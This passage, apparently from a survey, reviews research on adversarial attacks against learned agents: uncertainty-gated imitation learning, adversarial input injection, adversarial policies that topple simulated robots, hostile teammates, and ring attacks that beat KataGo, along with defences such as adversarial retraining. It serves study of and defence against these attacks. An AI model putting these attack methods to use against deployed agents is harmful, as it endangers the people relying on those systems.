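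In *ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025), the robot shows the teacher what it plans to do when it is uncertain. The teacher can approve the plan, demonstrate a better one, or relabel a mistake as a correct response to another command. For example, if the robot reaches for the wrong object, the attempt can serve as a demonstration of picking up that object. The system adjusts its uncertainty threshold to catch a chosen share of the robot's failures. It also asks the teacher at random, because otherwise it would miss failures in which the robot was confident.

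Luijkx and colleagues compared ASkDAgger with SafeDAgger, ThriftyDAgger and a plainer gated DAgger on four simulated tasks of packing objects and putting blocks in bowls. For each method and task, they trained ten robot policies on 300 demonstrations each. ASkDAgger earned at least as much reward as the others on every task, with clear gains on objects outside the training commands. The teacher also had to demonstrate fewer actions from scratch, because approved and relabelled plans counted towards the 300. None of the tasks had an opponent trying to avoid or trigger the gate, and they mention no such test in their review of earlier gated methods.

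### Dangerous states that look familiar

In this comparison, Luijkx and colleagues aimed to catch 90% of failures and had the robot ask for help at random 20% of the time. The uncertainty threshold alone therefore has to catch 87.5% of failures, since 0.875 + 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.9. In ordinary use, the 12.5% it misses are spread among many different failures. An opponent who found one of these could cause it every time, and the share of failures caught would fall from 90% to the 20% caught by random questions. If the robot were still learning, the teacher would see the problem after five attempts on average and could correct it. If the company had switched off the random questions after training, the threshold might never catch it.

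Goldwasser and colleagues carried out a similar attack on classifiers of handwritten letters. For each of eight letters, they found one example that a classifier misread and made 3,000 copies of it with a single pixel slightly changed. They mixed these copies with an equal number of ordinary letters and tested SelectiveNet, a neural network trained to reject low-confidence inputs. On a set in which half the letters were capitals, which were absent from its training data, it rejected 45.89% and had an error rate of only 0.81%. On the set with the copies, it rejected 24.04% and had an error rate of 76.78%. The 76.78% presumably refers to the copies alone, because half the set consisted of ordinary letters.

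SelectiveNet evaluates each input separately, so it cannot detect the repetition. A simple version of Goldwasser and colleagues' method compares the test inputs with the training inputs as groups, and achieved low error while rejecting few ordinary letters. A car company might likewise detect a repeated manoeuvre in its fleet's records, but only after it had worked a few times.

Plaut and colleagues' distance check avoids this problem only if states with similar descriptions carry similar risks. Their 2025 paper gives an example in which the risk of cancer jumps when a spot on an X-ray reaches a size of 3 mm. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm would then have to count as very different despite being almost the same size. The algorithm doesn't need the full description of a state, but it needs a reliable measure of the state's distance from earlier ones. A learned detector may not provide one when an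 opponent is looking for its errors. Goldwasser and colleagues note that Carlini and Wagner got past all ten detectors they studied in 2017. Those detectors were meant to spot altered images, and attacks through ordinary actions may be easier to detect, since Gleave and colleagues found unusual activations in their victims' networks.

### More requests than a helper can answer

An adversary can also deliberately make a learner ask for help. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) introduced a model of this problem, in which an adversary adds any number of inputs to a stream of ordinary ones. The learner must predict or abstain on each input as it arrives. Every wrong prediction counts as an error, but abstaining counts as one only on ordinary inputs.

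*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for learners that know the distribution of ordinary inputs. It makes at most d log(1 + T) / log(4/3) mistakes on T inputs and abstains on at most two ordinary inputs on average. For d = 10 and a million inputs, that is at most 480 mistakes, however many inputs the adversary adds.

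Without that knowledge, the learner has to trade mistakes against needless abstentions. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, prove that even for some classes with VC dimension 1, an adversary can force an average of at least √T/32 mistakes or √T/2 needless abstentions over T inputs. For a million inputs, that is about 31 mistakes or 500 abstentions. Their algorithm kept both to around T^(3/4), and Blanchard and colleagues later reduced this to √(dT), the best possible rate.

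These rates apply to an adversary who fixes the added inputs in advance. A driver who watches how the car reacts can adapt, and the known guarantees against adaptive adversaries cover only certain classes, such as linear classifiers. With ten features and a million inputs, Blanchard and colleagues' bound for linear classifiers exceeds a million even if its unstated constant is 1, so it guarantees nothing at that scale.

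Not penalizing abstentions on added inputs makes sense in Blanchard and colleagues' motivating example, a processor that guesses which branch of a program to run next. If it abstains, it waits for the answer, as it would have done without guessing. Yu and Blanchard also suggest that an abstention could prompt human review. If an adversary supplied 500,000 of a million inputs and the learner abstained on all 500,000, the model would not penalize any of those requests, but one person would need 58 days without a break to answer them at ten seconds each. If an automated car stops instead of asking for help, an adversary who wants to block it succeeds.

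The bounds in Cohen and colleagues and in both papers by Plaut and colleagues include requests caused by an opponent. In Plaut and colleagues' algorithm, each answer also covers nearby states, so an opponent confined to a limited region eventually runs out of unfamiliar states. That can take a long time. A five-dimensional cube contains 100,000 cells a tenth as wide as the cube, and the opponent might trigger a request in each. The bounds limit only the total number of requests, so an opponent could cause many at once, but the algorithms assume that every answer arrives before the learner has to act.

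A fixed rate of help requests, as in ThriftyDAgger, would keep the helper from being overwhelmed. But an opponent could then use up the allowed requests through strange but harmless behaviour, leaving the learner without help in the next dangerous state.

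## Experiments with simulated robots

Gleave and colleagues were the first to show clearly that an opponent can, with a modest amount of computing, find states that harm a victim, even when the victim has practised against opponents for hundreds of millions of steps. Theorems about opponents who choose the learner's states do not establish how hard the harmful states are to find.

The victims were policies from a collection that Bansal and colleagues released in 2018. They control robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each policy receives the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own robot's joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints. The policies learned by self-play, not by imitation, for between 680 and 1,360 million steps.

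The attack covered four games:

- In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it.
- In Kick and Defend, one humanoid takes a penalty kick and another keeps goal.
- In Sumo Humans, two humanoids meet in a round arena, and the first to fall loses.
- Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged robots.

Gleave and colleagues froze each victim's policy, trained five adversaries against it by reinforcement learning from different random starting points, and kept the best. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the victim. Training each one took about eight hours on four processor cores. The adversaries had no access to the victim's network. They received a reward for winning and a penalty for losing or drawing, with no rewards during the match.

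In the blocking game, the resulting adversary never stands up. It drops to the ground and lies in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched. The adversary wins 86% of its matches, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. The adversarial goalkeeper in the penalty game never stands up either.

### What makes the runner fall

To find out whether the adversary's posture caused these falls, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner by replacing its reading of the blocker's position with a fixed value typical of the start of a match. They left the rest of its policy alone. Blinding hurt the runner against a normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. Against the adversary, however, the blinded runner won 99% of its matches. The adversary had therefore been winning through what the runner could see, rather than by physically obstructing it.

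Gleave and colleagues tested opponents that moved at random and opponents that exerted no force. Like an adversary on the ground, these are unfamiliar to a runner, but they won less than 1% of matches in the blocking and sumo games. Both presumably end up on the ground too, so a fallen opponent is not enough to make a runner fall. In the penalty game they won as often as 30% to 50% of the time, though some of those wins may have nothing to do with confusion, since a kicker can miss on its own.

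These victims, then, seldom lose just because an opponent's behavior is unfamiliar. Unlike the random blocker, the adversary has searched for postures that harm the victim. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, give the runner 500 steps to finish, so 20 million steps amount to at least 40,000 matches, enough to find faults that random movement would rarely expose.

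Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activations of each victim's network over 20,000 steps against each opponent. They fitted a statistical model to the activations recorded against one normal opponent, then used it to measure how probable the activations against the other opponents were. Activations against the adversary were the least probable, as one would expect if it had pushed the victim off its training distribution.

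This evidence has limits. The random opponent produced activations almost as improbable as the adversary's, yet it hardly ever won outside the penalty game. In Sumo Humans, normal opponents that the model had not been fitted to looked as abnormal as the random one. A detector based on this measure would therefore raise false alarms about ordinary sumo wrestlers, which gives less reason to hope that attacks through ordinary actions are easy to detect. The records also seem to cover whole matches, including steps at which the victim was already losing its balance, so some of the abnormality may result from the failure rather than cause it.

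### Weaker results in sumo

A wrestler that falls in Sumo Humans loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in a stable position in the centre of the arena instead of lying down. One of the three victims fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it. The adversary won 62% and 45% of matches against the other two, which was worse than normal opponents did. The adversary did much worse still in Sumo Ants.

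Gleave and colleagues suggest that the two bodies differ because of the number of inputs the adversary controls. A humanoid's opponent receives 24 numbers describing its joint positions, while an ant's receives 15, and more numbers allow more combinations that never occurred in training. But the two games also differ in other ways. A four-legged robot is presumably harder to topple, so a wrong action does it less harm. In the imitation theory, this would mean a smaller u, which alone could make the robot harder to beat.

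Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, provide a cleaner test of the idea that extra inputs create extra openings for an adversary. In their game Simple Push, two agents move around two landmarks, and only one agent knows which landmark is the target. The standard attack failed to find a successful adversary. The researchers then let each agent send the other a symbol at every step. The symbols had no effect on movement or scoring, so an ideal player would ignore them. The attack succeeded with 50 or 100 possible symbols but failed with 10. Since the bodies and the rules stayed the same, these results support the idea.

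The blinded runner shows that more information helps these learned policies against normal opponents but can hurt them against adversaries, whereas it should never hurt an ideal player.

### How far the imitation theory applies

These victims did not learn by imitating an expert, so the bounds on behaviour cloning do not apply to them. In self-play, the blocker's earlier versions had no reason to lie down in one particular way, so the runner's faults when facing a blocker in that position did not reduce its reward during training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) conjectures a similar cause for a Go program's mistakes.

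The failure also differs from the one in the three-state game, where the clone had no information about the right action in state 3. The runner already had a policy that could get past the adversary, as it showed when blinded, but seeing the adversary made it act differently. An expert asked about this situation would probably have said to keep running, though it would have been hard to know which of countless postures to ask about.

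Compounding error may contribute after the runner takes a bad step, because it then has to recover its balance while still seeing the adversary. The experiments cannot separate this from the direct effect of the adversary's posture. Blinding the runner only after its first misstep might separate the two, but when Gleave and colleagues blinded it, they fixed its view of the adversary for the whole episode.

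### Retraining the victim

The obvious remedy is to train the victim against its attacker. Gleave and colleagues tried this in the blocking game, retraining the runner either against the adversary alone or against a random mixture of the adversary and a normal blocker.

Both versions of the runner cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. The runner trained only against the adversary could no longer play well against a normal blocker. The one trained on the mixture did better, but the normal blocker won 57% of matches against it, up from just under half.

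They then froze the retrained runners and repeated the attack. The new adversaries won at least as often as the original adversary had, and they also beat the original runner, but they used a different method: lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner. Retraining seems to have removed the weakness to confusing postures, at least as far as this attack could find, but the runners could still be tripped. Gleave and colleagues took this as a reason to try the defence on a larger scale.

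*Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) shows that how well a retrained victim resists attack depends on which adversaries it was retrained against. The paper introduces adversaries that learn partly by imitation and retrains victims against a mixture of these and the older kind. In Kick and Defend, these victims won 87% of matches against the older adversary, compared with 62% to 71% for victims retrained with other attacks. The mixture had no such advantage in Sumo Ants. These figures measure resistance to an existing adversary, which is an easier test than facing a new one trained against the retrained victim.

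Czempin and Gleave trained new attackers to test their defence, which replaces the victim's single self-play partner with a population of opponents that differ only in their random starting points. They tested it in Simple Push and in Laser Tag, where two agents on a grid score by hitting each other with a beam. In Laser Tag, attackers needed fewer than 15 million training steps on average to outperform a self-play victim, and almost twice as many to outperform one that had trained against 80 opponents. However, the defender had to train all 80 opponents for as long as the victim, which increased its total training roughly 80-fold.

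The defence also only delayed the attack, as adversaries that kept training eventually outperformed the population-trained victims on average. Against self-play victims, the adversaries' average performance got worse after 20 million steps, which Czempin and Gleave attribute to unstable training. In Simple Push, training against two opponents protected the victim as well as training against sixteen, perhaps because the game has only a handful of strategies. If the necessary population depends on the number of strategies rather than the number of states, the defence could be practical in some large games, but results from two small games are not enough to establish this.

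### Stronger attackers

Failing to find an adversary may only mean that the search was poor. The original attack explores by adding random noise to the adversary's actions. Zheng and colleagues added a bonus for reaching states that earlier attempts had rarely visited. One part of the bonus counts the novelty of the adversary's own states and another the novelty of the victim's, with a weight ξ between them:

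bonus = (1 − ξ) × novelty of adversary's states + ξ × novelty of victim's states.

Their attack won 83.91% of matches in the blocking game and 56.96% in the penalty game. When they reran the original attack, it won 59.64% and 47.02%. The 59.64% is far below the 86% that Gleave and colleagues reported, possibly because the 86% belongs to the best of five adversaries. The penalty results are less impressive than they look, since random and motionless goalkeepers had won up to half their matches in the earlier experiments.

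The new attack worked well with ξ at 0.5 or 1, but at ξ = 0 its win rate in the blocking game fell to about 60%, no better than the original attack. In the formula, setting ξ to 0 removes the reward for pushing the victim into new states, so that part of the bonus appears to account for the improvement. Zheng and colleagues credit the other part, but that does not fit their formula. The improved adversary also stays on its feet and intercepts the runner, so some of its extra wins may come from ordinary blocking rather than from confusing the victim. Zheng and colleagues did not repeat the blinding test, which could distinguish the two.

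An attacker can also search faster with access to the victim's network. Casper, Killian and colleagues (*Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, 2022) tested this in a simulated football game where each policy controls a team of eleven. They trained 20 victims for 50 million steps each, first against a scripted program and then against one another. Some adversaries saw only the game. Others also received either the victim's action probabilities and its estimate of how well it was doing, or the activations of its last hidden layer, or both.

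Every kind of access helped. Adversaries that saw the activations did as well after 5 million steps as ordinary ones did after 50 million. Developers usually have this access and outsiders usually do not, so the method is more useful to people testing a policy before release. If the developers publish the network, attackers gain the same advantage. The victims had less training than the humanoids, and the experiment measured goals, not how unfamiliar the victims' situations were. It is therefore better evidence of how fast the search works than of why the victims fail.

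### Hostile teammates and bystanders

Many learned agents work in teams, and an attacker might take over one member. In *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, McCalmon and colleagues took over one team member in three games and cut the team's reward by between 33% and 89.6%. A team that loses a member would do worse even if the others played perfectly, so these figures include both the lost work and the effect of misleading teammates.

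In one of the games, three agents try to cover three landmarks. Without interference, they covered 1.61 on average. When the compromised agent acted at random throughout, the average fell to 0.50. The most damaging attack lowered it to 0.49, so searching for harmful actions added almost nothing to the damage. The random agent also seems to have disrupted its teammates. As a rough estimate, if each agent had contributed a third of the original 1.61, two agents playing as before would still have covered about 1.07. Agents that have learned to rely on a partner may be more sensitive to behavior that is merely unfamiliar than the runner was to a random blocker.

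Searching for the actions that would change the teammates' behaviour most mattered more when the attacker could interfere at only a quarter of the steps. Those actions reduced coverage to 1.01, while random actions reduced it to 1.31. In one recording, the compromised agent left a landmark just before a teammate arrived, and the teammate spent the rest of the game standing between two empty landmarks.

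The attack reduced coverage to 1.01 when the attacker knew its teammates' policies, but only to 1.15 when it had to clone those policies from observation. Liu and colleagues suspect that the clone made compounding errors, because the attack led the team into states absent from the recordings. An attack that relies on imitation can therefore push the attacker's own clone off its training distribution too.

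In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) used real robots to distinguish more clearly between the effect of losing one agent's work and the effect of that agent steering the others. Ten small wheeled robots had learned in simulation to gather in one place. One of them then became an adversary that tried to keep the robots apart. Under earlier attack methods, including that of Gleave and colleagues, the adversary drove away and the rest gathered as usual. Under the new method, another robot left the group and joined the adversary.

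The new adversary earns a bonus for moving each teammate's behaviour towards a target action. A second program learns by trial and error to pick the targets that produce the worst result for the whole team. In a battle in the computer game StarCraft II, the attack split a team into two groups that reached the enemy at different times and scattered their fire. The attack was the most effective method in 10 of 12 simulated tasks. Li and colleagues believe the robot experiment was the first test of an adversarial policy in the real world. They ran each method ten times in that experiment, and the new attack's advantage over every earlier method was statistically significant.

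An adversarial teammate can always do damage by refusing to cooperate, but this reveals little about the victim's weaknesses. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) excludes most such sabotage by requiring the adversary's policy to be a best response to some possible partner. The adversary chooses this imagined partner to minimize the real victim's score. An adversary that lowers its own score just to lower everyone else's would normally fail this requirement, so the remaining damage comes from behaviour that would make sense with a different partner.

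Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, object that attackers can rarely control a team member's actions. Their attack instead alters what a member observes, a form of the sensor tampering that Gleave and colleagues had considered unrealistic. Which assumption is more plausible depends on the system. Controlling an agent is more plausible in traffic, where an attacker can drive a car, than in a warehouse, where few people can take over a robot.

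An adversary may not need a role in the victim's task. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained bystander agents that belong to neither side. They assumed that a bystander does not know the victim's rewards and sees only part of the world, so they rewarded it for estimated damage to the victim and for delaying the victim's task. The bystanders reduced win rates by 87% to 96% on four StarCraft II maps, and by 80% and 40% in two simulated driving scenarios. Existing defences did not stop the attack. Because bystanders are rewarded for delay, they can succeed by getting in the way, so a fall in the win rate does not show that the victim was confused.

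### Training against an attacker from the start

Recent work on four-legged robots includes the attacker while the policy is still being trained. *CoMaTrack* (2026) comes closest to the case of an agent that learns by imitation. A simulated robot has to follow a person identified from a verbal description, while a second robot competes to follow the same person, blocks the view and crosses the first robot's path. Both robots start from the same policy, trained by supervised learning, and then improve by reinforcement learning against each other. Supervised learning gives them reasonable initial behaviour, and the competition adds states that the supervised stage may have lacked.

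Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, train against two kinds of opponent in turn. In their game, two robots on a field of 5.2 by 3 metres race to reach each other's end. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Training has two stages:

1. An adversary whose only aim is to make the robot break these rules trains against a policy whose only aim is to keep them. The result is a safety filter, which lets safe actions through and replaces the others.
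2. With the filter switched on, the robot learns to win against current and past versions of its opponent.

A perfect filter would provably not lower a player's payoff at equilibrium if both sides commit to safe manoeuvres. This result does not cover reckless opponents or learned filters, which are never perfect.

The strongest opponent they tried against their robot won 11% more of the games than it lost. Against robots trained by eight other methods, the strongest opponents had margins of 54% to 75%. But all the opponents came from a fixed pool of policies produced by the nine methods. The victim policies in Gleave and colleagues' experiments also beat a range of opponents until someone trained an adversary specifically against them. The 11% is therefore a lower bound on exploitability, and a new attacker might win by considerably more.

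Wu and colleagues also added the finished filter to robots that had trained without it. The share of games without a safety violation rose by up to 22.4 percentage points, but win rates changed by no more than 7.4 points, and the robots remained easy to exploit. The filter kept overriding the unsafe actions these policies proposed, so they were acting in a different environment from the one they had trained in.

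The final test was a version of the game with a real robot and a human opponent, whose tactics the robot had not met in training. The robot succeeded in seven of ten trials both as attacker and as defender, while the best alternative succeeded in five as attacker and six as defender. There were few trials, and the difference in defence is a single game. A person trying to win for the first time is also a much weaker test than an adversary with 40,000 matches of practice.

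## Experiments with Go programs

The robots Gleave and colleagues attacked moved less skilfully than people do, so they may have lost because they were not very good. The best Go programs play far better than any person, so testing attacks on them removes this doubt.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an enemy group by filling all its liberties.

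KataGo, created by David Wu, was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the chance of winning. A search procedure uses these outputs to explore promising sequences of moves, then picks the move that does best. The unit of search is a visit, which is roughly one position examined. KataGo learned by playing against itself, training its network to predict the move its search would choose and the winner of the game.

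### Winning with a ring of stones

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against a frozen copy of KataGo. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. The adversary started with a random network and learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo. When it searched ahead, it predicted its opponent's replies with KataGo's network instead of its own. An adversary that loses every game learns little, so the researchers began training against an early version of KataGo without search, then moved on to later versions and more search.

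The first adversary trained for only 20 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100 graphics processor). It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early and then passed too, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The team then barred KataGo from passing early and trained a second adversary against this version for 2,223 GPU-days, which they estimated at 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) list it as 10% in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* because they use a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute.

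The second adversary lets KataGo form a large ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. In one game in *Adversarial policies in Go*, it starts this encirclement at move 74 and takes more than a hundred moves to complete it. When the adversary captures the ring, KataGo loses too much to recover. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it first, and Tseng and colleagues note that an amateur would do this almost every time.

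The table gives the second adversary's results against KataGo without the ban on early passing.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and ten million visits take over an hour per move on a fast home computer. The adversary used only 600 visits. It loses to human amateurs, so its wins against KataGo do not come from playing better Go.

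Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the adversary was still predicting KataGo's replies rather than those of its new opponents, and a player that loses to amateurs should hardly ever beat such programs.

People can learn the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. *Human games* records a win by Pelrine against KataGo at 100,000 visits. Other players have since used rings to beat several more programs.

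### Why more search was not enough

Wu traces the weakness to how networks judge whether a group is safe. In a forum thread, *Ars Technica article about go*, he suggests that a network learns something like walking along a group in every direction and adding up the liberties on the way. This works for a group with ends, but on a large ring the walk never stops, so the network counts the same liberties repeatedly and rates a dying group as strong. By Wu's estimate, the method works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a harder one.

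The network's internal activity fits this account. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, so that a ring was complete in one and open in the other. The activations differed strongly in a few channels of the 26th layer but were fairly similar in the layer before. A later KataGo network that had trained on ring positions differed from the original in a similar way.

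Ten million visits are not always enough to expose such a mistake. A typical Go position allows around 250 moves, so examining every continuation would use up ten million visits within three moves. To look further ahead, the search relies on the network to choose which lines to follow and to judge the positions where they stop. If the network rates the ring as safe in all of those positions, extra visits mostly repeat the error. The search can correct it only when the explored lines reach the capture, and by then it may be too late to save the ring. In games that KataGo lost, its estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, then reversed shortly before the capture, often just one move before.

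More search makes KataGo a stronger player but doesn't give it an independent way to judge rings. It does help, cutting the adversary's win rate from 97.3% to 72%, but few users could run that much search.

The failure also differs from the compounding error of a cloned policy, because one persistent error is enough to lose the game, even if it leads to no others. KataGo helps build the ring, then misjudges it move after move, like the clone in state 3 of the three-state game.

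### Three defences

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, and each failed against a newly trained adversary. In the table, an "old attack" is one that predates the defence, and the computing figures include training any earlier adversary that the new one started from.

| Victim | Old attack's wins | New attack's wins | Computing for new attack, as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|
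| KataGo with hand-made positions, May 2023 | 0% at 32 visits | 47% at 4,096 visits | 13% |
| The same, December 2023 | 0% | 65% at 4,096, 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| The same, May 2024 | 3% at 4,096 | 75% at 4,096, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of retraining | About 3% at 300 | 59% at 4,096, 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Transformer network | 2.5% at 512 | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

KataGo's developers introduced the first defence in December 2022, when they began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-made positions with rings. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as players found new kinds of ring. The original adversary stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues restored its success by training it for another 1,155 GPU-days.

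In February 2024 the developers added positions from two newer attacks. By May, one attack's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% and the other's from 91% to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained an adversary that builds a larger, oblong ring. This took 293 GPU-days of extra training, compared with 1,098 for the ring attack it replaced. More than a year of defensive training had therefore not clearly increased the compute needed for the next attack, though they suspect the earlier attack's training schedule was inefficient.

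The "gift" attack, one of the two newer ones, works without a ring. It sets up a position in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one in return. A rule against repeating an earlier position forbids that capture, and the adversary rescues a group that had seemed dead. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, well above the 64 or so that KataGo needs to be superhuman, and took 6% as much computing as the victim. It became much less effective at higher visit counts, presumably because KataGo's mistake is punished within a few moves, soon enough for a search to find.

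For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary against the latest victim and training the victim against the latest adversary. In the victim's training, 18% of games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play. Each victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary it trained against, though it rarely reached 100%. The training also reduced the victim's general skill somewhat. With 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo won 66% of its games against the final victim.

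They trained one more adversary in the series against that final victim, with the results in the table. They also trained two adversaries that had played no part in the nine rounds. One started from an early network that had not yet discovered rings, but it found a ring attack anyway and won 81% of games at 512 visits, using 5% of the victim's computing. The other used a different ring and won 91% at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits, however, these two adversaries won only 4% and 5%, as *Iterated adversarial training* reports. The nine rounds therefore made some new attacks much harder against a victim with plenty of search, but the adversary that continued the series still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

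The third defence was a different network design. KataGo's network was convolutional, which means each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points. Wu had suggested that this encourages the faulty way of counting liberties. A transformer can relate any two points on the board directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that uses one from scratch by self-play. They estimate that it reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 visits.

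The original adversary won a few games against the transformer without having played one before. After 409 more GPU-days of training, it won 78%. Most of the compute behind the 467% in the table went into the original adversary, and the extra training took less than the 563 GPU-days used to train the victim. The convolutional design cannot be the whole cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues think another likely cause is self-play, which seldom produces the kind of group the attack exploits.

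Later work complicates this explanation. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares a convolutional network with one that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. Both learned from a million games between strong human players, not from self-play. The researchers played 30 games against the original adversary from each of 24 openings that already contained rings. The adversary beat the convolutional network 70.44% of the time and the mixed one 23.91% of the time.

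These two networks learned by imitation, so the theory about missing states applies to them more directly than to KataGo. The convolutional network's result suggests that a program can have trouble with rings even without self-play. Part of the trouble may be that both networks were small and the openings were difficult. The mixed design did much better, but Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against it, and hand-made positions had also protected KataGo well against the original adversary.

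KataGo has continued to improve. In April 2026 its project site announced a large new network, and AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games, reports that KataGo has since released a transformer design that is stronger at about the same speed. Neither announcement mentions rings, and nobody appears to have published an adversary trained against these networks. Their greater strength in ordinary games is only weak evidence that they are safe, because the networks that lost in 2022 were also superhuman.

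### Adversarial retraining and DAgger

Repeated retraining resembles DAgger. Both methods run the learner, add the states it reaches to the training data, retrain it and start again.

In DAgger, the states that come up depend mainly on the learner's own behaviour. Retraining adds an adversary that looks for states where the learner does badly. For KataGo's hand-made positions, people chose the states based on attacks they already knew.

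The two methods also differ in where they get the correct action. DAgger asks an expert and treats the answer as correct. In the nine rounds of retraining, the victim's network learned to predict the moves chosen by its own search, which used 300 visits. Because that search relies on the same network, it can at first recommend moves that lose the ring. The correction comes from the results of the games. Losses lower the network's estimate for positions with a threatened ring, so the search begins to prefer moves that save it, and the network then learns to predict those moves. An amateur could have pointed out the right move immediately, but the procedure did not include asking one.

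Both methods then retrain a single policy on old and new data. In the Go experiments, the training data still contained games from every earlier round, which helps explain why each victim could also beat the older adversaries. Unlike DAgger, however, the Go experiments had a second learner, because the adversary also improved between rounds in response to the victim's progress.

DAgger's guarantee covers the states that the learner itself visits in a world with fixed rules. A guarantee against every opponent exists for an idealized form of retraining. Suppose the learner uses a no-regret method to choose a mixture of M fixed policies in each round, and then faces an exact best response to that mixture. After N rounds, it picks one of its N mixtures at random for each new game. Against any opponent, its average win rate is then at least

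v − √(ln M / (2N)),

where v is the win rate it could guarantee at equilibrium. In an even game, v is 0.5. With 1,000 policies and nine rounds, the formula gives a number below zero, so it guarantees nothing. Coming within five percentage points of v would take about 1,400 rounds.

The Go experiments did not meet these conditions. The adversaries were only approximate best responses, and three of the nine seem to have got stuck during training, since they did poorly against victims that the last adversary could beat. Tseng and colleagues also kept the final network instead of a mixture of all the networks. MAIL-BRO has a similar loop, but its learner receives correct answers from an expert.

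### Loops that add best responses

A single network has to learn each new defence without losing the old ones. The double-oracle method, which Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum introduced in 2003, keeps a list of policies for each player instead.

1. Start with a short list of policies for each player.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium of the small game in which players may use only the policies on their lists.
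3. For each player, find the best response to the other's equilibrium mixture, considering every policy in the full game.
4. Add these responses to the lists and return to step 2. Stop when no response earns more than the equilibrium of the small game.

In rock-paper-scissors, if both lists start with only rock, the best response is paper, so both lists gain paper. In the game restricted to rock and paper, both players choose paper, and the best response is scissors, so both lists gain scissors. With all three moves on the lists, the equilibrium is to mix them evenly, and no response does better, so the method stops with an equilibrium of the full game. The method always stops in a finite game, because every round before the last adds at least one new policy and there are only finitely many.

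Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues proposed in 2017, extend this loop to games too large for exact calculation. The method uses reinforcement learning to train a neural network as an approximate best response, plays all the policies against each other to estimate the results, and calculates a mixture of the policies from those results.

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top level of human play in the computer game StarCraft II in 2019, used a related arrangement called a league. Its main agents trained against themselves and against a growing collection of past players. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole, and copies of them joined the collection. The agents started from policies trained to imitate human games.

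Tseng and colleagues suggest that PSRO might discover ring attacks and train them away. The proof that double oracle stops gives little reassurance, because it sets no useful limit on the number of rounds. Rock-paper-scissors has only three policies to list, while rings in Go can differ in size, position, the shape of the group inside and the number of liberties on each side. Five such features with ten possibilities each would give 100,000 kinds of ring. If each round removed only one kind, nine rounds would leave 99,991. An adversary that has found one winning ring also has no reason to look for a second, so a round may reveal only one weakness however long it lasts.

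Each round in the Go experiments also took a lot of computing, roughly 500 GPU-days or more, and attackers used 18 times as much as defenders. A hundred such rounds would take over twice as much computing as training the original KataGo. Attacks that need less computing, as Tseng and colleagues propose, would help, but the number of rounds depends mostly on how much of what a defender learns from one ring applies to others.

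### Too few examples or a missing concept

One interpretation is that KataGo has seen too few kinds of ring. Rings are very rare in ordinary games, and only a few tenths of a percent of its self-play games start from the hand-made positions. The nine rounds of retraining supplied far more games with rings, but each adversary tended to repeat one shape, so the victim saw many examples of only a few kinds. Each defence did work against the attacks it had covered, which fits this interpretation.

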